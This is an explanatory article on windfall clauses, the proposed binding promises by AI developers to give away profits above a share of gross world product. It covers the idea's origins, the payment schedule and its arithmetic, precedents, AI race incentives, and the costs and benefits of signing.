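# Windfall clauses: promises by AI developers to share extreme profits

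## What is a windfall clause, and where did the idea come from?

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. The company makes the promise before anyone knows which developer, if any, will earn that much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in a 2014 book, and researchers at the University of Oxford published a detailed proposal for it in 2020. They wanted a way to share the gains if AI made a handful of firms enormously rich. Other researchers have since argued that the promise might also make AI development safer, because developers with less to win would have less reason to rush.

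### The three parts of the promise

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) define a windfall clause as an "ex ante" commitment to "donate" a significant amount of any "extremely large profits". They explain each of these terms in *The Windfall Clause*, a short conference paper that preceded the full proposal.

The clause is "ex ante" (Latin for "beforehand") because it has to be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning the profits in question. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of such profits gives up very little by signing, but it would give up a fortune if it waited until it expected to earn them. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, illustrated this in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). He said he was happy to commit on the spot to giving 75% of a trillion dollars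 to charity if he ever got that much.

The clause is triggered by the "extremely large profits", which the conference paper describes as profits that no firm could earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. A contract needs a number, so the full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggests defining windfall profits as yearly profits, before income tax, of about 1% of gross world product or more. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, was about $85.8 trillion in 2018, which would have put the threshold near $860 billion. The report measures profits against the world economy because a sum that looks astonishing today might look modest if AI had made that economy several times larger. The threshold only approximates the scenario the conference paper describes, since a firm could in principle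 reach it without any breakthrough in AI.

A schedule, which they call the windfall function, sets how much a company owes at each level of profit.

"Donate" means, roughly, that the money must benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing whatever harm the profitable AI causes. The 2020 report leaves open what the money should buy, but it does define the two parties to the contract. The signatory is the developer that has agreed to the clause. The distributor is the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The clause is more than a statement of good intentions because the signatory owes the money to the distributor, which can demand it. The clause transfers only money, so the signatory keeps control of its AI.

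### From a book to a contract

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* deals with the prospect of machines that far outperform people in nearly every field. In a chapter that discusses collaboration, he proposed the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book, he favoured starting to collaborate early because nobody yet knows who would gain most from it. So early on, few people think the project important enough to negotiate over, but they could still agree to a loose norm.

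Bostrom offered the windfall clause as an example of how a business could honour the principle and still make money in the usual way. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Everything above it would go to humanity, either in equal shares or by some other universal moral criterion. Bostrom thought a firm could adopt this at almost no cost, since managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote outcomes. He suggested that states could likewise agree that if one of them ever produced more than, say, 90% of the world's output, it would share the excess.

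The 2020 Oxford proposal set its threshold close to Bostrom's trillion dollars, which was about 1.2% of world output in 2018. Under Bostrom's proposal, a firm would hand over every dollar of profit above that ceiling, but the Oxford version always lets a signatory keep part of the next dollar, so the firm never has a reason to hold its profits down.

For several years, nobody did much with the idea. O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute interview that people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, liked it but worried that a promise to give away a vast sum might breach company directors' duties to shareholders. In the summer of 2018, the Oxford institute asked O'Keefe, then an intern, to research the question. He concluded that American corporate law allowed the promise, then worked on the design of the clause.

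O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, from the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, published the full report in 2020. The report discloses that the AI developer OpenAI was one of several funders and, by the time of publication, also employed O'Keefe.

### Why its designers wanted it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue for the clause mostly on grounds of fairness, and they start with work. Earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created others, but AI that could do almost any task a person can do might leave people with no new jobs to move into, and so unemployable through no fault of their own. They do not predict this, but they think a real chance of it is reason enough to prepare, since a signatory owes little or nothing if the windfall never comes.

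Wealth could also become more concentrated even if most people kept their jobs. Automation can shift income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already a small group. AI may also favor very large firms, because serving one more customer costs little and data from one line of business can help in another. The gains would then go to the shareholders of a few companies in a few countries, who might gain political influence as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues add that economists disagree about how concentrated the industry will become.

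They also hoped for a calmer transition. People who lost jobs to automation would have a cushion, and people who expected a share of the gains would have less reason to support drastic measures. It would also help to debate who gets what before anyone becomes extremely rich. Their last reason was trust. By 2020 many AI developers had published ethical principles, and critics had dismissed some of these as "ethics washing". A company that signed a binding contract would send a costly signal, which is harder to fake than a statement of values.

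The last of these reasons is hard to reconcile with O'Keefe and colleagues' effort to convince companies that signing costs little. A costly signal persuades people because an insincere company would not be willing to pay for it, but an insincere company might sign a windfall clause if it expected never to pay. The clause would still have some value because it would bind a company that did make extreme profits, but only if someone could enforce the contract.

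The arguments about jobs and wealth have a different limit, since they apply to the clause only if a single firm captures much of the money. Suppose AI put millions of people out of work while a dozen large firms divided the profits. Each firm's profits might stay below 1% of gross world product, and the clause would then yield little or nothing for the people it was meant to help. O'Keefe granted in the interview that this could happen. The report presents the clause as a tool for one unlikely scenario and leaves the others to other policies.

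Its authors were also "not very confident that, all things considered, [the clause] ought to be adopted". But they thought it was promising enough to investigate, and expected the discussion to be useful even if the clause was rejected.

### Racing, and what a large prize does to it

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or states, compete to be the first to build some very powerful system, because the winner stands to gain far more than the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential mathematical model of such a race. In the model, precautions slow a team down, so a team that takes fewer of them can finish sooner. How careful the winner was then determines how likely its system is to work as intended and how likely it is to cause a disaster.

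Suppose a laboratory is a few weeks behind its rival and could overtake it by skipping a month of safety testing. Skipping the tests raises both the risk of disaster and the laboratory's chance of winning, and the more winning is worth compared with losing, the more testing it makes sense to skip. The rival can reason the same way and cut its own testing. Both may end up roughly where they started in the race, but with a more dangerous system at the end. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet that stops only when neither side would gain by cutting further. That may happen before all precautions are gone, because a disaster would ruin the winner's prize too. The argument assumes that safety and speed conflict. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, questioned that assumption, since customers might reward careful firms and some kinds of AI might need safety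 work to be useful at all.

A windfall clause could make such a race safer, because a winner that must give away part of the prize is less far ahead of the losers. The 2020 report hardly mentions this possibility. Where it does discuss racing, it treats it as something the clause might make worse, since investors might prefer companies that had not signed and so leave the more public-spirited developers behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) developed the race argument fully by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. It notes that the original proposal aimed at equity, and calls the clause's ability to promote safety surprising. This is perhaps less surprising given that Bostrom was one of the race model's three authors, and that his discussion of collaboration a year later contained both a warning about races and the first sketch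 of the clause.

### Earlier promises of a similar kind

Companies have given away profits before, sometimes on a large scale. O'Keefe and colleagues collected examples to show that their proposal was less strange than it looked, though none of the examples closely matches it.

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. The profits became a political liability, and the company feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for 100 million Belgian francs to pay for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, depending on the method of conversion. The governor turned it down because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company was earning. The profits were a windfall, but the offer was a single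 voluntary gift for one colony, made after the company had earned the money. Under a windfall clause, the company would have owed the money by contract to a distributor whose job was to accept it.

The "5 percent club" was an informal group of leading American firms in the 1960s and 1970s that gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. It is a precedent for many companies taking on the same obligation together and basing it on pre-tax profit. However, its members gave out of ordinary profits, with no threshold to reach first. The club also had no contract entitling anyone to the money, which a windfall clause would need to be enforceable.

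Google's pledge is a closer match on timing. When Google filed to sell shares to the public in April 2004, it said it intended to give its charitable foundation employee time and about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form". It followed through in 2005 with a commitment that the Associated Press reported at $1 billion. In the interview, O'Keefe likened this to a windfall clause, since a stake in a young company costs little when the company pledges it and can become very valuable if the company does well. But Google stated only an intention and could decide the details itself. Its pledge also applied to ordinary as well as extreme success, and the share would have stayed at about 1% however rich the company became. The money would go to the company's own foundation, whereas the 2020 proposal calls for safeguards against a signatory directing the money to serve its own interests.

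The precedent with the most similar structure comes from public funding of sports arenas. When American local governments help pay for a private arena, the contract sometimes gives the public a share of the proceeds if the owner later sells the team at a windfall price. Lawyers call this a windfall clause too. It is binding, both sides agree to it in advance, and it pays out only if the owner does unusually well. But the public has already paid for its share with a subsidy, while an AI developer would be promising the money in return for goodwill and less political pressure. Among AI developers, O'Keefe and colleagues could point to OpenAI, which in 2019 had capped what its investors could earn and promised the excess to a nonprofit.

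## How much would a company owe, and is any company close to owing it?

Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), and little until they passed 1%. At the time, they knew of only one company above the 0.1% threshold, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. The American chipmaker Nvidia has since passed it because of demand for AI hardware, but would need almost five times its current profits to reach 1%.

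### The schedule

The windfall function works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of a company's yearly profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their numbers as a proof of concept and thought the ideal function might look very different.

The table below also shows what each bracket would mean in dollars today. It uses a GWP of $126.3 trillion, the 2026 projection in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

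| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of GWP | Rate owed on that slice | The slice in 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $126 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.6 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues work through an example in which a company makes a $5 trillion profit from AI in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They chose the profit figure only to make the arithmetic easy.

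- The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of GWP.
- It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion. That takes it up to 1% of GWP.
- It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profit. About 95% of the payment comes from the last slice.

### Why the average rate is so much lower than the top rate

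The rates in the schedule are marginal, meaning they apply only to the next dollar of profit. The average rate, which is the total payment divided by total profit, is always lower.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in 2026 dollars | Amount owed | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $264 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $6.31 trillion | $1.02 trillion | 16% |
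| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $25.3 trillion | $8.60 trillion | 34% |

A company in the 20% bracket still pays only 0.9% on the part of its profit that lies below 1% of GWP. Compared with a flat 20% charge, it saves 19.1% of that first part. The saving stays the same size however much more the company earns, so it matters less and less as profits grow. If *p* is the company's profit as a percentage of GWP, then for any *p* between 1 and 10:

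average rate = 20% − (19.1% ÷ *p*)

At *p* = 2 this gives about 10%, and at *p* = 10 about 18%. Likewise, in the top bracket, a company with profits of 20% of GWP pays the 50% rate on only half of them. Even a company whose profits equalled GWP would owe about 47% of them.

Over most of the plausible range of profits, the company's owners would keep more than four-fifths of the pre-tax profit, so it would be misleading to describe the clause as a promise to give away half of an AI fortune.

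### What the schedule is designed to do

O'Keefe and colleagues list six aims for a windfall function: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness.

Transparency means that outsiders can easily check whether a company has paid what it owes. Brackets help because most people know them from income tax. The calculation needs only two inputs, the company's profit (including subsidiaries) and an estimate of GWP from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. Clear terms prevent disputes and are easier to enforce. The contract would also need to specify how GWP is measured, because the methods give very different results. The IMF projects $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, but $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. The first payment would fall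 due at $126 billion of profit on the first measure and at $223 billion on the second.

The brackets are percentages of gross world product, so if AI made the world economy ten times larger, a company would need ten times the profit before it owed anything.

Adequacy means that the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause. The 20% and 50% rates are meant to achieve this. O'Keefe and colleagues say that $488 billion could do a lot of good, and it could certainly fund an enormous charitable programme. However, it is only about 0.18% of GWP in their example. Divided equally among ten billion people, it would give each about $49 a year, which would not replace anyone's wages. If AI left much of the world without work, as in the scenario they worry about most, this schedule would fund help for the worst-off but not a general income.

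Under the 1% bracket, which provides the pre-windfall commitment, a company would start making small payments well before it earned a windfall, at about the rate that a typical large American company already gives to charity. These payments would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the clause to be binding. The distributor would also have to start operating while the sums were still modest, so people could settle how it should work before anyone stood to gain or lose a fortune. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that asking for money earlier might deter some companies from signing.

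Incentive alignment means that a company should always be better off earning more. The schedule achieves this because no marginal rate reaches 100% and each higher rate applies only to profit above its line. If a company instead owed 20% of its entire profit once it passed 1% of GWP, crossing that line in 2026 would raise its bill from about $11 billion to about $253 billion. It would then have to earn roughly another $300 billion before its owners were as well off as they had been just below the line, so it would have good reason to stop growing or to waste money. Under the actual schedule, a company that crosses the line owes 20 cents of the next dollar it earns.

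A company could still reduce what it owes under the schedule by moving profit from one year to another. If it earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next, it would owe about $264 billion at 2026 levels. If it earned 1% in each year, it would owe about $23 billion on the same total profit. Basing the payment on average profit over several years would remove much of this saving. Companies could also hide profit in more familiar ways.

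Finally, competitiveness means that signing should not leave a company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that have not signed. A company owes nothing on ordinary profits under the schedule, and the 20% rate is slightly below both the American corporate tax rate and the global average. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the payments to a second layer of taxation, which they think a company could bear because any company earning more than 1% of GWP must already be extremely competitive. This argument is reasonable for a company already earning that much, but less convincing for one still raising money, because investors might prefer rivals that had not signed. This is the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues consider payment in shares.

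### Where today's companies stand

In the 2018 figures that O'Keefe and colleagues used, Apple was the most profitable technology company and the second most profitable company overall. Its profits were about 0.06% of GWP, below the 0.1% threshold, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco was above the threshold, and if it had signed, it would have owed 1% of its profits beyond that point. This contradicts their statement that no company yet earned enough to owe anything. They found no company in history whose profits had exceeded 1% of GWP.

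The threshold has risen since then because the world economy has grown. By the IMF's figures, 0.1% of GWP was about $87 billion in 2018 and will be about $126 billion in 2026.

Nvidia's profits have grown much faster. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company made $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, roughly double its profit in the same quarter a year earlier and more than Apple earned in all of 2018. Even if Nvidia had only matched that year-earlier profit in each of the three quarters in between, it would have made about $163 billion over the full twelve months, well above the threshold.

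At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia would make about $261 billion in profit a year, or 0.21% of GWP. If it had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the amount above $126 billion, or about $1.35 billion, which is roughly two days' profit. The true bill would be somewhat higher because the clause counts profit before tax. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share purchases in that quarter.

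These figures put Nvidia in the 1% bracket, but they don't show whether any other company has reached it. Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Saudi Aramco would each owe something for 2026 if they earned more than about $126 billion before tax, but the sums would be small unless they earned far more. A company with $150 billion of profit would owe about $240 million. The same threshold would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. To owe anything, either would need a yearly profit larger than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, which was $115.8 billion.

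Nvidia earned about 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter from hardware for AI data centres. A windfall clause signed only by the companies that build leading AI models could therefore miss a company making very large profits from supplying them.

In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that a company's profits would ever jump quickly from the 0% bracket to the 20% bracket, so a signatory would have plenty of practice with small payments. But the 1% bracket between them covers only a tenfold range of profits. If GWP stood still, a company whose profits doubled every year would cross that bracket in a little over three years, or in just over two if it started at Nvidia's current level. Nvidia may well not keep growing at that rate, but its last year suggests that the practice period could be short.

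The other assumption concerns the top bracket, which covers profits above 10% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company reaching it, because even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to half of GWP. Nvidia's margin in its latest quarter was 56% after tax. At that margin, a company would need sales of about 18% of GWP. That is still an extraordinary amount, and a company that size might not be able to keep such a margin, but the bracket is less remote than the original calculation implied.

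### Other triggers and other ways to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues expected others to change the schedule. The easiest changes would be to move the thresholds, alter the rates or replace the brackets with a smoothly rising rate. A smooth rate would remove the jump from 1% to 20%, but fewer people would be able to work out what a company owed.

A function could also take account of tax, which the illustrative schedule ignores for simplicity. A signatory would owe tax on top of its payments under the clause. American law lets a company deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, and a signatory would exceed that limit once its profits reached about 1.9% of GWP. If it paid the 21% federal rate on all its profit, it would then keep about 61 cents of the next dollar in the 20% bracket and about 31 cents in the top bracket. Its owners would still gain from higher profits, but by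 much less than the schedule alone suggests.

The terms could also vary between signatories. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with a better chance of a windfall might promise a smaller share. This could persuade the leading companies to sign. But the companies most likely to have to pay would then promise the smallest shares, which could greatly reduce what the clause raised.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a trigger based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, especially promising. A company can reduce its reported profit by spending more, but it cannot easily push down its share price without angering its shareholders. But share prices depend on what investors expect the company to earn later, so a developer could owe a huge sum in a year when it had made no profit, and would have to borrow or sell new shares to pay it. If the expected profits never came,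 it would have given away money for a windfall it never received.

The company could promise to pay in shares, which it would create for a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. Suppose it has 900 million shares and creates another 100 million for the nonprofit. The nonprofit then owns a tenth of the company and receives a tenth of all future dividends, while every other shareholder's portion shrinks by a tenth. The company needs no cash when the promise is triggered, but the nonprofit gets no income until it sells some of its shares or the company pays dividends.

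Giving the nonprofit shares could also make it easier for a signatory to raise money. The company could sell later investors preferred shares, which would give them a claim on the windfall ahead of the nonprofit's, so they would have less reason to choose a company that had not signed. But the company could also reduce the value of its promise by selling more preferred shares, so the contract would need to limit how many it could sell. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the nonprofit's shares non-voting, so it would gain no control over the company's AI, but directors would owe it the same legal duties as other shareholders. The company might also have to amend its charter to create the new class of shares.

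**Bonds that convert into shares.** A bond is normally a loan to a company, but under this proposal the company would give the nonprofit contingent convertible bonds, which would turn into shares only if the company earned windfall profits. The nonprofit would hold a definite legal claim from the day of signing, and would not have to persuade a much richer company to issue shares years later. The weakness is that the bonds would convert all at once. A schedule with brackets adds 20 cents to the bill for each extra dollar, but a single conversion point would take a large stake from the existing owners as soon as the company crossed it, so they would have a strong reason to keep profits just below it. Issuing several batches of bonds with different conversion points would soften the problem. The nonprofit would also presumably keep its shares if profits later fell, whereas under the cash version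 the payments would stop.

**A cap on returns per share** would limit the total each share could pay its owner, and any dividends beyond that would go to the distributor. OpenAI similarly limited its first outside investors to 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million. A cap deals with inequality between individuals more directly than a charge on company profits does, because it limits how much a few lucky early investors can make. A charge on profits treats those investors the same as a pension fund that bought its shares last week at a high price.

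A cap per share has no fixed relation to the size of the world economy. A company that raised little money could start paying the distributor long before it earned 1% of gross world product, while one that raised trillions might earn far more than that and still owe nothing. Once investors reached their cap, their shares could never pay them another dividend. The cap would then work as a 100% marginal rate on their share of further profits, so they might not care whether the company earned any.

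## Why would a company sign?

Signing a windfall clause is voluntary, so developers will do it only if they think it is in their interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signatory would gain public goodwill, recruit more cheaply and face less risk of punitive taxes or expropriation, for an expected cost of about $649 million. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than they suggest. Their cost estimate is roughly right for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but for a leading developer the cost could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

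### Goodwill

The argument about goodwill draws on research into corporate social responsibility, or what companies do for society beyond what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which companies that do more for society also perform better financially. They describe a virtuous cycle in which generosity improves a company's reputation, and the better reputation brings in money for more generosity. But the correlation could also arise because profitable companies can afford to be generous.

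The public also has to believe the promise. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found a mixed reception. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see what came of it. Gary Marcus, a longtime AI expert, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor" while keeping control. A windfall clause would partly address Marcus's complaint, because an outside body could demand the money. It would do less to satisfy Buchanan, because a signatory might go decades without results to show.

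### Cheaper recruitment

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. If that held for AI developers, the wage savings alone could pay for the clause. A company with 1,000 specialists earning $400,000 each would save $152 million a year and recover the clause's $649 million cost in a little over four years.

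The figure comes from *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* by Nyborg and Zhang (2011). They matched official records on about 109,000 full-time employees of Norwegian firms with surveys by Universum, a company that advises employers on attracting staff. Universum had asked students and young professionals to name up to five ideal employers and tick the qualities they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of people naming it who ticked social responsibility.

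The 38% figure is the estimated wage difference between a firm ticked by everyone and one ticked by nobody, but no firm in the data scored above 88%. The comparison also did not control for industry, so it partly reflects differences between industries such as health care and oil. The estimated gap is 0.385 in the logarithm of wages, which is a difference of about 32%, not 38%.

When Nyborg and Zhang controlled for industry, the gap fell to 24% for men and almost disappeared for women. When they also controlled for other qualities, such as a reputation for treating the sexes equally, the gap was 18% for men and about 6% for women. These figures compare the two extremes of the scale. A more typical difference in reputation of 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) goes with wages about 3% lower for men.

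Nyborg and Zhang also did a preliminary check of about 6,400 survey responses from young professionals and found no clear relationship between respondents' self-reported wages and whether they thought their employer was responsible. The respondents were graduates in fields such as engineering, IT and business, so they were the group in the study most similar to AI researchers.

In a later review, *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, Nyborg describes this research as in its infancy and warns that lower wages need not mean higher profits, because being responsible costs money too. However, some experiments in the review suggest that charitable commitments may have a different benefit, attracting more cooperative people.

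In one experiment, people in groups of three could keep money or share it with their group. The experimenters doubled the shared money and split it equally among the members. Participants could join a group that paid them an extra 50 Norwegian kroner or one that sent a similar sum to the Red Cross. People in the Red Cross groups shared more, and they kept sharing in later rounds while cooperation in the other groups collapsed. In another experiment, workers tried harder when their employer gave a larger share of profits to charity. According to Columbia Business School, Vanessa Burbano found that workers ask for less pay from firms that advertise their social responsibility, and that top performers are the most willing to do so.

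The donations in the two laboratory experiments were immediate, whereas a windfall clause offers a small chance of a donation decades later, so it may not motivate people in the same way. AI developers' staff do seem to care about giving, though. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its programme for donating shares. But Anthropic matches their pledges by as much as three to one, so any loyalty the programme brings is expensive.

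### Protection from governments

O'Keefe and colleagues' third argument is that a company could not count on governments letting it keep windfall profits. If AI had put millions of people out of work, voters might demand that the state tax the company heavily or seize its assets. A company that was going to lose the money anyway would do better to promise to give it away first, because people give more credit for a voluntary gift than for paying tax. Signing might also protect a company abroad, since a government that seized it would anger every other country expecting a share.

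AI companies face a real political risk. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the proposal alongside growing populist discontent with AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked to lawmakers from both parties about giving the public a stake in AI companies.

It is less clear that a windfall clause would reduce the risk much. If the distributor shared the $488 billion from O'Keefe and colleagues' example equally among ten billion people, 350 million Americans would receive about $17 billion in total. The federal corporate tax on the same company's $5 trillion profit would raise about $1 trillion. An American government that wanted money for its own citizens would still have good reason to raise taxes, and a private contract could not stop it.

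A company with a public-spirited reputation can still come into conflict with the government. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, yet it has been in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company included this dispute among the risks it disclosed to investors. Axios suggested that the dispute had drawn attention to the company's public benefit status.

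Signing could even attract hostile attention, because politicians might conclude that the company expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that it should suggest the opposite, because directors who look after their shareholders will be less willing to sign the more likely they think a windfall is. They admit that the public may not reason this way. Their reply also raises a problem for the clause, since it implies that the companies most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign.

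### What the promise would cost

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing would cost a company in 2019 if it had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year from 2060. Under their schedule, a company would owe that amount on a profit of $5 trillion. All amounts are in 2010 dollars. For simplicity, they assume the payments never change or end.

A payment due decades from now costs a company less than one due today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for their capital. The calculation then has three steps:

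- They multiply each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. The first payment is 41 years away, so it counts for about 1.3% of its face value, or $6.49 billion.
- Adding up all the later payments, each worth a tenth less than the one before, makes the total ten times the first, or $64.93 billion.
- Multiplying by the 1% chance gives $649 million.

As a formula:

1% × $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $649 million

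Multiplying by 0.9 is not quite the right way to discount at 10%. A dollar invested at 10% becomes $1.10 after a year, so a payment due in a year should be divided by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a discount rate of about 11.1%, and over four decades the difference matters:

1% × $488.12 billion × 11 ÷ 1.1⁴¹ ≈ $1.08 billion

The published figure is therefore about 40% too low on its own assumptions. The choice of rate matters even more, since an 8% rate would raise the cost to about $2.8 billion.

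O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost $649 million, about 60% more than the $414 million in cash that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The corrected cost, $1.08 billion, is about 2.6 times Gilead's donations. But both comparisons set the cost of a permanent commitment against a single year's giving. At a 10% discount rate, $1.08 billion is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever, or roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave in 2015. So O'Keefe and colleagues were right that a company with a remote chance of a windfall would give up little by signing.

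O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise can be worth much to the public even though it costs a company so little, because the public should not discount the future as steeply as shareholders do. At an annual discount rate of 10%, a dollar in 2060 is worth about two cents to an investor in 2019, but extreme concentration of wealth would harm people just as much in 2060 as it would today. They add that the clause could reassure people worried about AI even if it never paid out.

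The table below repeats the calculation for a leading developer. It uses the corrected method and keeps the payment at $488.12 billion a year, but changes the odds and the starting date. It illustrates how the cost varies with those two assumptions and does not forecast any company's prospects.

| Chance of owing the money | Payments start in 41 years | In 20 years | In 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
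| 1% | $1.1 billion | $8.0 billion | $21 billion |
| 5% | $5.4 billion | $40 billion | $104 billion |
| 20% | $22 billion | $160 billion | $414 billion |

If a company had a 20% chance of owing the money starting in ten years, its expected cost would be about $414 billion, 384 times the corrected figure for 2019. The higher probability multiplies the cost by 20, and the earlier start multiplies it by about 19. The true figure might be higher. The world economy will be smaller in ten years than in 2060, so a $5 trillion profit would be a larger share of it and the company would owe more.

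Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Canelakes. An expected cost of $414 billion would be more than a quarter of that. However, a 20% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, would be worth about $4.2 trillion before tax, so investors seem to be assuming much worse odds or discounting more heavily. Whatever the odds, the clause in this example takes just under a tenth of the windfall. Signing therefore costs a company almost nothing if it hardly expects a windfall, but if most of its value depends on one, the promise could cost shareholders close to a tenth of what they own. The gains in goodwill and recruitment might be no larger in the second case.

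### Would only unlikely winners sign?

The clause could therefore attract many signatories and still raise nothing. Suppose that two leading developers each have a 40% chance of a windfall and refuse to sign, while ten smaller companies with a 1% chance each agree. Ten of the twelve companies would have signed, but the clause would have only a 10% chance of ever paying out.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two replies. First, a likely winner should compare signing with the taxes or seizure it would otherwise face, rather than with keeping everything. This reply is only as strong as the argument about political risk. Second, the benefits of signing start immediately and the costs come much later, so signing could be worthwhile even if the two were equal in size. This reply fails in the calculation above because the $414 billion already allows for the delay, so the benefits would have to be worth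 that much in today's terms.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat the project as urgent because signing becomes more expensive as a windfall comes closer. Bova and colleagues also rely on early signing. In their account, companies can sign while a windfall is remote, and the clause starts to affect their decisions only once they see transformative AI as plausible.

Companies that seem unlikely to win are still worth signing up, since some of them may become leaders. If Anthropic had signed when it was founded in 2021, its founders and first investors would have given up very little expected profit, and the clause would now bind one of the leading developers.

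Anthropic's promises suggest that the companies with the best prospects may still be willing to give large amounts, but may avoid binding promises and keep control of what they give. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its public benefit fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026. That is far more than the 2019 estimate of what a windfall clause would cost, but the company wholly owns the fund. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, but the prospectus describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

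### Would investors go elsewhere?

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed, and O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives like this. Their best answer is the version of the clause that pays the distributor in shares and lets new investors buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of the distributor's.

Paying in shares instead of cash makes little difference by itself. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can buy the same amount back for cash. Either way, $1 billion passes from the shareholders to the distributor.

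Ranking the new investors first does not solve the problem either. Priority normally matters when a company cannot pay everyone, as in a bankruptcy, but a bankrupt company owes nothing under the clause. The clause applies only when profits are enormous, and then there is enough for every shareholder to receive something. The distributor's share of those profits still dilutes the new investors' share, whatever order the claims are in.

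To protect new investors fully, the company would have to exempt their shares from the clause. Suppose it did, and the new investors came to own 80% of the company, which made $5 trillion in profit. If the company still owed the full $488 billion, the original owners would have to pay it out of their $1 trillion portion, losing almost half. They would also gain nothing from further profit in the 20% bracket, since their 20 cents of each extra dollar would go to the distributor. If the company instead owed money only on the original owners' shares, the payment would fall to about $98 billion. The company could then reduce it further by selling more exempt shares and using the money to buy back original ones.

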